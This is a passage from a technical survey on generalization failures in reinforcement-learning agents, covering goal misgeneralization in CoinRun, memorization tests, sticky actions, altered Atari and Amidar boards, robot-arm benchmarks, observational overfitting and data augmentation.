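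The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent remains capable in a changed environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting. They use the term to describe behavior and don't require the network to represent a goal. When they turned another agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they count as a failure to generalize but not as goal misgeneralization.

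*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives exact figures for a similar experiment. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a player that only moved right and chose at random whether to jump. The difference is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it could arise without the agent seeking the coin. The trained agent avoids monsters and pits, so it travels farther and passes more coins. In one recorded episode, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

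The most direct check is to make the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues did this in their replication, and the agent's reward stayed nearly the same, so it must have hit most of the coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect. Both experiments show that the coin was not the main thing guiding the agent.

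Moving the coin left open whether the agents had learned to go right or to head for the wall, since the training coin always lay next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. A second part of the same network, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses actions.

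In another of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. This is a mistake if the designer cared about shape rather than color, but the training levels didn't specify which mattered.

Held-out levels test an agent only on what the generator varies. CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, so a high score on held-out levels is good evidence that an agent can handle new arrangements of these. It is not evidence that the agent can handle changes to anything the generator keeps constant, such as the position of the coin relative to the end of the level.

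### When only a few levels separate two goals

A generator might vary the coin's position only very rarely. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the shortcut goal is also optimal for the true goal, and *distinguishing* otherwise. In their main example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the shortcut is to go to the top left corner. A level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing.

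Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that follows the shortcut perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average return, training can end with a policy that follows the shortcut. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

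The same arithmetic applies to a held-out test. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the shortcut causes at most 10 failures in 10,000 test episodes. For an agent that succeeds about 98 percent of the time, chance alone typically shifts the number of failures by about 14. The generalization gap doesn't reveal the shortcut either, because the shortcut lowers the success rate about as much on training levels as on held-out ones.

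Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed distinguishing levels into the training set at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents followed the shortcut in two of three games until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. So no single safe percentage applies to every game.

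Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried concentrating training on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the method selects more of those levels. In the corner game, this kept the agent from learning the shortcut when only 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing. The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a game with keys and chests, one version that estimated this from the agent's past scores did worse than ordinary training.

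Without changing the training, a tester can put the distinguishing levels in their own set and report that score separately. To do this, the tester has to think of the shortcut first.

### Levels that people made

Generated levels are often a substitute for something else, such as levels designed by people. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents trained on generated levels play human-designed ones. They wrote generators for four simple arcade games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, and tested the agents on new generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game.

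Agents trained only on human-made levels generalized poorly. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, agents trained on a single human-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but on three of the other four they scored less than a player pressing buttons at random.

Training on generated levels helped to very different degrees. In Frogs, a version of *Frogger* where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents learned only when the generator started with easy levels and raised the difficulty after each win. These agents won 57 percent of new generated levels at the hardest setting, but they won none of the 120 episodes they played on each of the five human-made levels.

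In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, the agent scored about 63 percent of the maximum on the hardest generated levels and between 45 and 76 percent on the human-made ones. These scores suggest good transfer, but they come from a single trained agent, while the Frogs figures are averages over four agents.

Justesen and colleagues suspected that the generators were the reason agents did worse on some human-made levels. For each game, they plotted the layouts of 1,000 generated levels and the human-made levels as points on a two-dimensional map. In Solarfox, the human-made levels fell inside groups of generated ones. In Boulderdash, a digging game, all five human-made levels were far from the generated ones, and agents earned a smaller share of the available points on them. In Frogs, one human-made level has a river in the starting row, a layout the generator never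 produces.

The other four Frogs levels, however, lay close to a group of generated ones, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on them. The map measures overall similarity of layout, but a small difference in layout might matter a lot to an agent. So the results support the idea that transfer depends on the generator, but a tester can't tell from such a map whether an agent will succeed on a given level.

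### Seeds and named settings

A seed identifies a level but gives no information about its contents. The levels generated from seeds 17 and 18 may differ in everything the generator controls. If an agent fails on one and succeeds on the other, the tester can't tell whether the cause was a wider pit, a faster enemy or a different background.

According to Kirk and colleagues, the main weakness of benchmarks built entirely on seeds is that an experimenter can usefully change only the number of training levels. To learn how an agent copes with one particular kind of change, the experimenter has to label the generated levels afterwards or take the generator apart. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 generated levels from seeds, some in combination with settings that the experimenter controls directly.

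When a generator has named settings, a tester can choose exactly how the test differs from training. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in a new combination. A test with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range, which is usually harder. A generator that exposes only seeds would mix these cases together, so the tester couldn't tell which kind of novelty the agent had trouble with.

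Shah and colleagues set the position of CoinRun's coin as a percentage of the level's length. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it. This result is better than one might have predicted, since Kirk and colleagues warn that standard methods give little reason to expect success outside the training range. The agents probably learned "go to the coin", which works at any position, because even a little variation made "go right" unreliable.

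A drawback of named settings is that the tester has to think of each one, whereas a random generator can produce awkward combinations that nobody planned. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that the experimenter fix the settings under study and generate the rest at random. MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game *NetHack*, lets the experimenter describe a level in detail and leave any part of it to chance. The same approach would suit generated versions of apps, where a tester may want to change one menu deliberately and fill the database at random.

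### Levels that nobody can finish

A generator can also produce a level with no solution, such as a maze with a wall surrounding the goal. Cobbe and colleagues tried to prevent this in Procgen. In one game the generator never puts two obstacles side by side, because they could block the way, and in another it places locks and keys only where the player can still finish the level. They believe that more than 99 percent of levels in each game are solvable but do not guarantee it.

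If 1 percent of all levels are impossible, the best possible score on a large test is still about 99 percent. The effect varies more in a small training set. A set of 100 levels has no impossible ones about 37 percent of the time and three or more about 8 percent of the time. A perfect player would score 100 percent on some training sets and 97 percent or less on others, while scoring about 99 percent on held-out levels, so small gaps between training and test scores can appear in either direction without any overfitting.

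Deliberate changes to a level carry a greater risk, since the generator's safeguards may not cover them. The CoinRun generator is designed to make the coin's usual position, at the end of the level, reachable, but a coin at a random position might be on an inaccessible ledge. Langosco and colleagues therefore put the coin only in accessible places. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the best agent, which had trained further on levels with moved coins, collected 71.70 percent of the coins. So at least that many were reachable, but the result doesn't show how many of the rest were.

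A program can check whether a maze is solvable by searching for a path to the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used graph algorithms to calculate the best possible return on each level. Some of their test levels were unsolvable, so they used the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a practical ceiling. When no solver exists, a successful run by any human or program proves that a level is solvable. But a tester who discards every level that the available players fail will also discard the hardest solvable levels, because a failed run doesn't prove that a level is unsolvable.

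## Memorization and the tests that miss it

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, agents completed nearly all of those levels but failed a third of new ones, so they had evidently memorized something. Researchers use "memorization" to mean at least three different things, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

On the five-by-five board, a player may memorize the sequence "right, right, right, up, up" and play it without looking at the screen, much as Brute does. One accidental extra move to the right makes the sequence fail, so a tester can detect the memorization on the same board where the player trained.

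Another player may look at the screen at every step but have learned what to do on only ten boards. It recognizes each board by the position of the pit and heads for where the coin is on that board. If an accident moves the robot one square sideways, the player still finds the coin because the pit hasn't moved. The tester needs a board the player has never seen to expose the memorization.

An agent may also have learned a shortcut, such as "go right". Testing on held-out CoinRun levels didn't expose this shortcut, but moving the coin did. A shortcut isn't strictly memorization, because it also works on levels the agent has never seen, but some papers call it that.

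### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much an agent can store about individual levels. There was some reason to expect the amount to be small, since reinforcement-learning networks are fairly small and an agent passes through many different states even on a few levels.

The game takes place in a maze with five objects. Two diamonds add 1 point each, two harmful objects subtract 1 point each, and a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 0.01 points each time it bumps into a wall, and 1 point if it hasn't taken the key within 200 steps. The best possible score is therefore 2.1, which the agent gets by collecting both diamonds and then the key. The simplest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares. The others measure 13 by 13 and contain either scattered blocks or walls that form corridors.

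The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Throughout training, a separate copy of each agent played held-out levels without learning from them. In all three kinds of maze, agents reached the maximum training score regardless of the number of training levels, so that score did not predict how well they would do on new levels.

They then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p in each training level, so that a diamond might subtract a point and a bomb might add one. The level's seed determined the signs, so they stayed the same whenever the agent returned to that level. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the test levels unchanged. With p = 0.5, an object's appearance carries no information about its value. An agent can do well in training only by recognizing each level and recalling which objects are good there,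 which doesn't help on a new level.

The table gives average scores in the empty rooms for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of the image.

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new levels | Random signs (p = 0.5), training | Random signs (p = 0.5), new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
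| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels and random signs, the agents scored 2.0 in training, so they must have stored most of about 5,000 signs. On new levels they scored slightly below the 0.1 that a player earns by taking only the key. The networks began to run out of capacity at 10,000 levels, but they still earned more than half of the maximum score in training. Each figure is an average over the three of 20 agents that scored best in training, so the table shows how much such networks can memorize, which may be more than they typically do.

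When p was 0.2, the training score even ranked the agents in the wrong order. Agents trained on 10 levels scored 2.1 in training and −0.3 on new levels. Agents trained on 10,000 levels scored only 1.6 in training, but they scored 1.5 on new levels because they had learned what each object is usually worth.

The type of network also affected generalization. Fully connected networks, which don't reuse filters across the image, scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 normal levels, the same as the convolutional networks. On new levels they scored only 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

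Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on simulated physical tasks. In one, a robot arm throws a ball at a goal. Agents easily memorized random rewards when they trained on a single seed, and so a single starting state. With 100 seeds, memorizing was much harder, and the agents mainly learned the true reward. The maze agents could still memorize random rewards with 1,000 levels, so how much an agent can memorize evidently varies a lot between tasks.

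### Sticky actions and random starts

Before separate test levels became common, researchers mostly guarded against memorization by adding randomness to the game the agent had trained on. With *sticky actions*, which Machado and colleagues proposed as the standard method, the emulator ignores the agent's choice at each step with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. A stored sequence of actions soon fails under these conditions. If it changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Sticky actions exposed Brute's memorization and barely affected DQN.

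*Random starts* vary the state in which the agent takes control. The emulator can wait for a random number of steps first, or the agent can take over partway through a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues consider these methods weaker. Nothing random happens after the start, so a method like Brute can still do well, and in Freeway the waiting has no effect. In a maze, the experimenter can start the agent on any empty square.

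Zhang and colleagues trained agents without any of these disturbances, then tested them on the same levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the empty rooms, agents that did badly on new levels still scored high under all of these conditions. Even agents trained on random rewards did, and they could do well only by memorizing.

### Why the overfitted agents passed

Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions so that they would not hinder algorithms that don't depend on the game being deterministic. A network that takes the screen as input doesn't depend on determinism, even if it has overfitted.

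Zhang and colleagues traced individual episodes, including some from an agent trained on ten corridor mazes. On a new maze, the agent picked up a nearby object and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. On a training maze, sticky actions pushed it off its route several times, but it found its way back and collected both diamonds. The researchers describe this behavior as a "soft" lookup table.

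The paper suggests two reasons why repeated moves did little to lower the agent's scores. First, the agent chose its actions partly at random during training, so it had probably already visited the squares next to its usual route. Second, repeating a move rarely does much harm, because the best action one step ago is usually still a reasonable one. In one episode the agent got the full reward at a stickiness of 0.99, meaning that the game almost always carried out its previous choice instead of its current one.

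A more basic reason is that sticky actions don't change the level. The agent can still recognize it by its walls and objects, so whatever the agent has stored about the level still applies.

Making the disturbance stronger doesn't help the test detect memorization. The researchers also tried a version that repeats the last action the game *executed*, so one early move can persist for many steps. At high stickiness, scores fell below zero. Yet the curve was almost the same for agents trained on 10 levels as for agents trained on 10,000, even though the two groups scored very differently on new levels.

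Random starts revealed more memorization in the corridor mazes. When the agent trained on ten levels began a familiar maze from a distant square, it spent all 200 steps trapped in a corner. An agent trained on 10,000 levels handled the same start easily. However, an agent that had memorized the random rewards in its 1,000 training levels also coped with a random start, because it had learned to navigate mazes in general. It went straight for the objects that were valuable in that level. These episodes were hand-picked, but they are consistent with the averages, and the researchers recommend testing on held-out levels even for games that already contain randomness.

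A high score under small random disturbances therefore rules out a fixed sequence of actions and shows that the agent can recover from small errors on the levels tested. It gives almost no evidence about how the agent would do on new levels, and none about whether it relies on a shortcut, since an agent that always moves right will keep moving right after a repeated button press.

A low score is ambiguous as well. In one episode, the agent trained on 10,000 levels lost a point because a sticky action, rather than the action it had chosen, moved it onto a bomb. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added random noise to the observations in the throwing task. At the higher noise level, the average return fell from −49.8 to −93.7 for agents trained on 100 seeds and from −99.1 to −114.8 for agents trained on one seed. The agents trained on 100 seeds had the larger drop even though they generalized much better,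 probably because their return was higher without noise.

### Randomness as a training aid

During training, by contrast, randomness sends the agent into states it would otherwise have skipped, and the agent learns from them.

Cobbe and colleagues tried two ways of adding randomness when training agents on 500 CoinRun levels. In one, a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. In the other, the agent got a larger bonus for varying its choices. Both improved performance on new levels by similar amounts, and by more than the standard remedies did. The agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with weight penalties, which may explain part of the difference. Agents trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also had 512 million steps but improved less. The researchers expect randomness to help less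 in games that are already unpredictable.

This is compatible with the maze study, where random starts and sticky actions during training slightly raised agents' scores on new levels. The same agents could still fit empty rooms with random rewards almost perfectly, so added randomness can improve generalization without preventing memorization.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, by Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), gives a theoretical reason why a few training levels are not enough. Those levels do not determine which environment the agent will face next, so on a new level it lacks information even if it can see the entire state. Ordinary training does not account for this uncertainty. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues for exploring more during training, which lets an agent confidently complete a level from more states.

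An Atari experiment shows how much overfitting can remain after training with sticky actions. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN in alternative modes that the original programmers had built into the games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, a DQN agent trained with sticky actions in the standard mode scored 31.4 in that mode. It scored 15.8 in a mode that differs only in that some cars change speed, while a DQN agent trained from scratch in that mode scored 29.9. In a mode with more and faster traffic, it scored 0.2, although repeating the single best action would have earned 5.0. The agent's scores in the modes with heavier traffic had risen early in training, then fallen as it adjusted to the standard mode.

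### Altered boards in Amidar

Many games have no generator to supply held-out levels. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the Atari game *Amidar* so they could alter its state directly. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and scores the first time it crosses each one, while five enemies patrol the grid.

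The researchers sort the game's states by how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the agent regularly reaches through its own play. *Off-policy* states are those it doesn't reach but another player could. *Unreachable* states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the usual start can produce.

To create off-policy states, the researchers let a trained DQN agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions. They also had it take over games from people and from other trained agents. To create unreachable states, they changed the board before play began by adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, shifting or removing enemies, or starting the player somewhere else.

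In the sample episodes, the altered boards hurt the agent's performance more than the takeovers did. In one case, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it brought the agent closer to completing the board. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments. It also consistently overestimated its future reward, whereas on the normal board its estimates were only slightly too high or too low.

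An altered board might be harder to play, so the researchers trained a new agent on each version. The new agent reached 77 percent of the normal score with filled segments and 90 percent with random starting positions. Both versions were clearly learnable, so most of the original agent's losses on them came from the agent itself rather than from harder boards. With enemies removed, the new agent reached only 14 percent. Removing enemies can hardly make the game harder, so this agent probably trained badly, and its score is a poor baseline for that version.

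Adding randomness during training improved generalization, as it had in CoinRun. Agents that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward on the altered boards and after human takeovers. Longer training raised the score on the normal board but seemed to make generalization slightly worse.

### Robots that repeat a motion

Robotics researchers have recently run into the same problem. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The most widely used benchmark for them, LIBERO, tests a model on its training tasks with tiny changes to the objects' starting positions, a mild form of random starts.

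In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models that score above 90 percent on LIBERO. Two failed completely once an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the third failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached to where the bottle had stood in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent after modest changes to the camera angle or the arm's starting position.

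Changes to the instructions, on the other hand, made little difference in the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and got almost the same movements as before. A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, much like the broken sine program. The tester also needs a change that *should* alter the behavior, such as a request for a different object.

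A robot can also succeed under changed conditions without adapting to them. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, calls this incidental robustness. In simulation, Xu made mugs and pots heavier, as if they were full, and indicated the change in the picture or the instruction. One white mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Across 23 tasks and six models, success fell, and most models lifted the heavy objects in much the same way as the light ones. Three models changed their movements, but in response to the new wording or image, not the weight. None of them lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do. Success rates alone would not have shown this, so Xu also compared the movements.

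## Recolored, redrawn and simplified games

Filling in a segment of the Amidar board or making a mug heavier changes the task itself. A tester can instead change only how the task looks, for instance by painting the floor of the five-by-five board green. If only the appearance has changed, a competent player should act exactly as before, and a lower score can suggest what the agent was relying on. Many changes that look cosmetic also hide something from the agent or alter a rule, which makes a lower score much harder to interpret.

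### The same game in a new picture

The *observation function* φ turns each state s into the picture φ(s) that the agent receives. An appearance change replaces φ with another function φ′ but leaves the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities unchanged.

If a player can always work out the old picture from the new one, it can act as before, so the best possible return cannot fall. Painting the coin blue instead of yellow meets this condition, and so does a dark theme in an app if all the text stays legible. Painting the coin the same color as the floor fails it because boards that require different moves now look identical, even though the coin still earns a reward of 1.

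### Scenery that gives away the answer

In the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, the agent earns reward by moving to the right, and a scoreboard with a timer sits in the corner of the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) mapped which parts of the screen most affected a trained agent's decisions. These included the timer, clouds and other background objects. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target, a reward of 5,000. Because the game is deterministic, an agent can use the timer alone to track its place in a memorized routine.

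They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, which raised the average reward on new levels by only about a tenth. It rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the small Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network, while the standard deviation between runs was 40.

*Observational overfitting* is their term for an agent's dependence on features of the picture that are irrelevant to how the game works. To study it separately from other kinds of overfitting, they kept one game fixed and varied only its observation function:

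φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here θ is the level number. The function f draws the useful features, such as the player's character, monsters and items, the same way on every level. The function g_θ draws useless features, such as textures and backgrounds, differently on each level, and h combines the two into one picture. All levels have the same rules and rewards, so if an agent does worse on a new level, the cause must be the features drawn by g_θ.

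These features are useless only across levels. Within one level, they can predict the right action perfectly, because g_θ computes them from the state. Suppose the state is a single number s and the right action is also s. The agent sees two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its action is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The useful feature x₁ always equals s, while the useless feature x₂ equals s on level A and −s on level B. On level A, any weights that add up to 1 give the right action. If training on level A starts with both weights at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, because the two inputs are the same, and stops at 0.5 each. The agent then acts perfectly on level A, but on level B its action is 0.5s − 0.5s = 0, whatever the state.

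Training on both levels would leave only one solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But a picture contains many more useless features, and it may take many levels to rule them all out. Song and colleagues prove for a simple one-step control problem that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the useless part of the solution, so a generalization gap must remain. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of useless inputs in longer control problems, which had 100 useful inputs and up to 1,000 or more useless ones.

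Bigger networks reduced the gap, even when the extra layers did not let them represent any new policies. To test memorization directly, the researchers hid the useful features, so an agent could succeed only by learning each level's scenery separately. On one control problem, the small Atari network memorized 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network memorized 2 but not 5, and a larger version could not memorize even 2. That larger version has the most weights of the three (823,000, against 600,000 for the smallest), so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network will memorize.

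The construction is simpler than a real game in that its useless features always occupy the same places in the input, while the scenery in a real game moves around the screen. A penalty on the weights for those fixed places would therefore solve the problem in the construction.

### Video backgrounds, raised paddles and hidden bricks

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black background of 16 Atari games with videos of driving cars, changing only the picture. Agents did much worse in many games and failed completely in some, but lost little in others. In a comparison on four games, they did best with the black background, worse with random flickering dots and worst with video. In Amidar, two of the learning methods scored almost as well with the dots as without them but far lower with video, so the background's unpredictability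 alone does not explain the drop there.

The agents in this experiment trained with the videos, and the test drew on the same 840 clips. The experiment therefore measured how hard the games are to learn against a moving background, although it is often grouped with tests of trained agents. The games may have been harder partly because objects were hard to see. The agents received small gray images, in which a gray ball can disappear against a gray car.

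The same researchers put videos behind simulated walking and swimming robots, and scores hardly changed. When they replaced the entire picture with random noise, two methods still learned equally good policies, so the robots must have been repeating a fixed pattern of movement without using the picture. Their stable scores with new backgrounds were therefore not evidence of robustness. Some robot-arm models similarly passed the test with reworded instructions by ignoring the instructions.

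In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) altered Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They raised the paddle by a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, or replaced the bricks with a moving target. They compared A3C, a standard learning method, with their own program, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.60 points and their program averaged 41.42.

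The contrast is large, but it is weak evidence of how much the change lowered A3C's score. The paper gives no score for A3C on the normal game, and A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with the 50 million or more usual for Atari agents. Its scores with the raised paddle also varied widely (standard deviation 20). The planner's result does show that the altered game was playable without further training.

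The original Atari game modes include both kinds of change. The Freeway modes altered the traffic. One mode of Breakout hides the bricks except for a flash when the ball hits them, and one mode of Space Invaders hides the aliens until the player shoots them. These two modes keep the same rules but put less information in the picture. Farebrother and colleagues also tested a Space Invaders mode that changes the rules by making the player's protective shields slide from side to side. The table gives the average scores of DQN agents after 50 million frames.

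| Change | Trained and tested on the normal game | Trained on the normal game, tested on the changed one | Trained and tested on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Space Invaders, sliding shields | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. Sliding shields did not make the game harder to learn, so the drop from 698.8 to 258.9 comes from the agent having specialized in the normal game. Invisible aliens did make it harder, and any DQN agent would probably have lost about 180 points. The rest of the drop is still large, and the agent's score of 179.0 is about the same as the 174.6 a player gets in that mode by repeating the best single action.

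Agents trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights lost only 9 percent of their score when the bricks became invisible, compared with 40 percent for ordinary agents. However, they scored lower than the ordinary agents on both the normal game (34.1) and the changed one (31.0), so the percentage drop alone would have made the weaker agents look better.

### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied the one-sided check on a larger scale. They tested agents mainly on games that they expected to be as easy as the originals or easier, to rule out greater difficulty as the reason for lower scores. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites selected cells of the console's memory while a game runs. It can freeze a car, remove an enemy or change a color without access to the game's source code,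 and it offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. The agent's task is unchanged and its opponent is if anything weaker, so an agent that watches the ball should still return it, but one that relies on the computer's paddle to locate the ball will miss.

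The researchers tested six kinds of picture-based agents on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes each. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, with sticky actions. The table shows results for three of them. Each score is an average over the middle half of the episodes, which reduces the effect of unusual ones.

| Game and change | What changed | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
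| Breakout, red bricks | Picture | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | not tested |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | Picture | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, black cars | Picture | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | not tested |
| River Raid, new colors | Picture | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | not tested |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | Layout | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
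| Pong, lazy enemy | Rules | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | Rules | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | Rules | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers subtracted a random player's score from each result and calculated the relative change. In Pong, where a random player scores about −20.6, PPO's advantage over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85 percent, while people's advantage rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55 percent. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played, and the other picture-based agents generally lost more.

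The human results come from 128 people recruited online. Each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. Scores rose from the original game to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in a game where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man* with a different maze.

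This is good evidence that most of the variations are playable, but weaker evidence about how people and agents differ in adapting. The participants always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. A group that played the original game twice would have shown how much practice contributed. The participants could also learn during the 15 minutes, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. A sample page of the participants' instructions also states what has changed ("All cars are stopped"). The participants were beginners with a lot of room to improve, and in Boxing they scored slightly below the random player on both versions.

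Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong results for DQN and PPO fit this conclusion well, but IMPALA lost only about 10 percent of its advantage in that game. The Freeway results are less clear, because neither PPO nor IMPALA failed in every arrangement of stopped cars. PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 in one arrangement but rose to 39 in another, with the cars at the edge. IMPALA did the opposite, scoring 35 in the first and 11 in the second. Some agents may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which works in traffic but not in front of a parked car.

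Removing enemies can also remove a source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to reach her baby but also scores by punching monkeys, and the trained agents had concentrated on punching. Without monkeys, they earned almost nothing, while people increased their scores fivefold by climbing to the baby. The agents had learned to pursue the reward they were trained on, so their failure doesn't show that they misread the new screen.

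The researchers also tested agents that received extracted objects instead of raw pictures. Color changes had little effect on most of these agents, but most rule changes still hurt their performance.

### Training on altered images

If an agent has learned to depend on a particular color, an obvious remedy is to vary the colors during training, but this takes some care in reinforcement learning. The agent's records contain the action it chose for the original picture and the reward that followed. If a programmer substitutes an altered picture, the training algorithm treats the action as a response to a picture the agent never saw.

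Raileanu and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called DrAC, which leaves the ordinary training calculation on the original pictures and adds two penalties. Let u(s) be the altered version of picture s. One penalty measures how far the action probabilities for u(s) are from those for s:

Σ π(a | s) ln[π(a | s) / π(a | u(s))], summed over all actions a.

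The other penalty is the squared difference between the agent's estimates of future reward, [V(s) − V(u(s))]². Suppose the agent chooses "right" with probability 0.8 and "left" with 0.2 for the original picture, but 0.5 each for the altered one, and estimates future reward at 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the altered one. The penalty is about 0.19 for the action probabilities and 0.09 for the reward estimates, and training pushes both toward zero. On the 16 Procgen games, DrAC learned useful behavior in settings where simply substituting altered pictures failed or led to a poor policy.

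As *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates it, the method assumes that the alteration satisfies

V(s) = V(u(s)) and π(a | s) = π(a | u(s)) for every action a.

An untrained network will not satisfy these equations, so the penalties train it to do so. This is harmless only if the equations hold for the *correct* values and actions, which the designer has to know because the algorithm cannot check it.

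Suppose a maze contains colored keys, and each key opens only the door of the same color. An agent holding a red key should go to the red door. If the programmer changes the key in the picture to blue and leaves the doors alone, the agent should go to the blue door, but the penalty trains it to respond as it did to the red key. With enough such examples, it will learn to ignore the color of its key, which it needs to choose the right door. Recoloring the key and its door together, so that the pairs still match, would leave the correct action unchanged.

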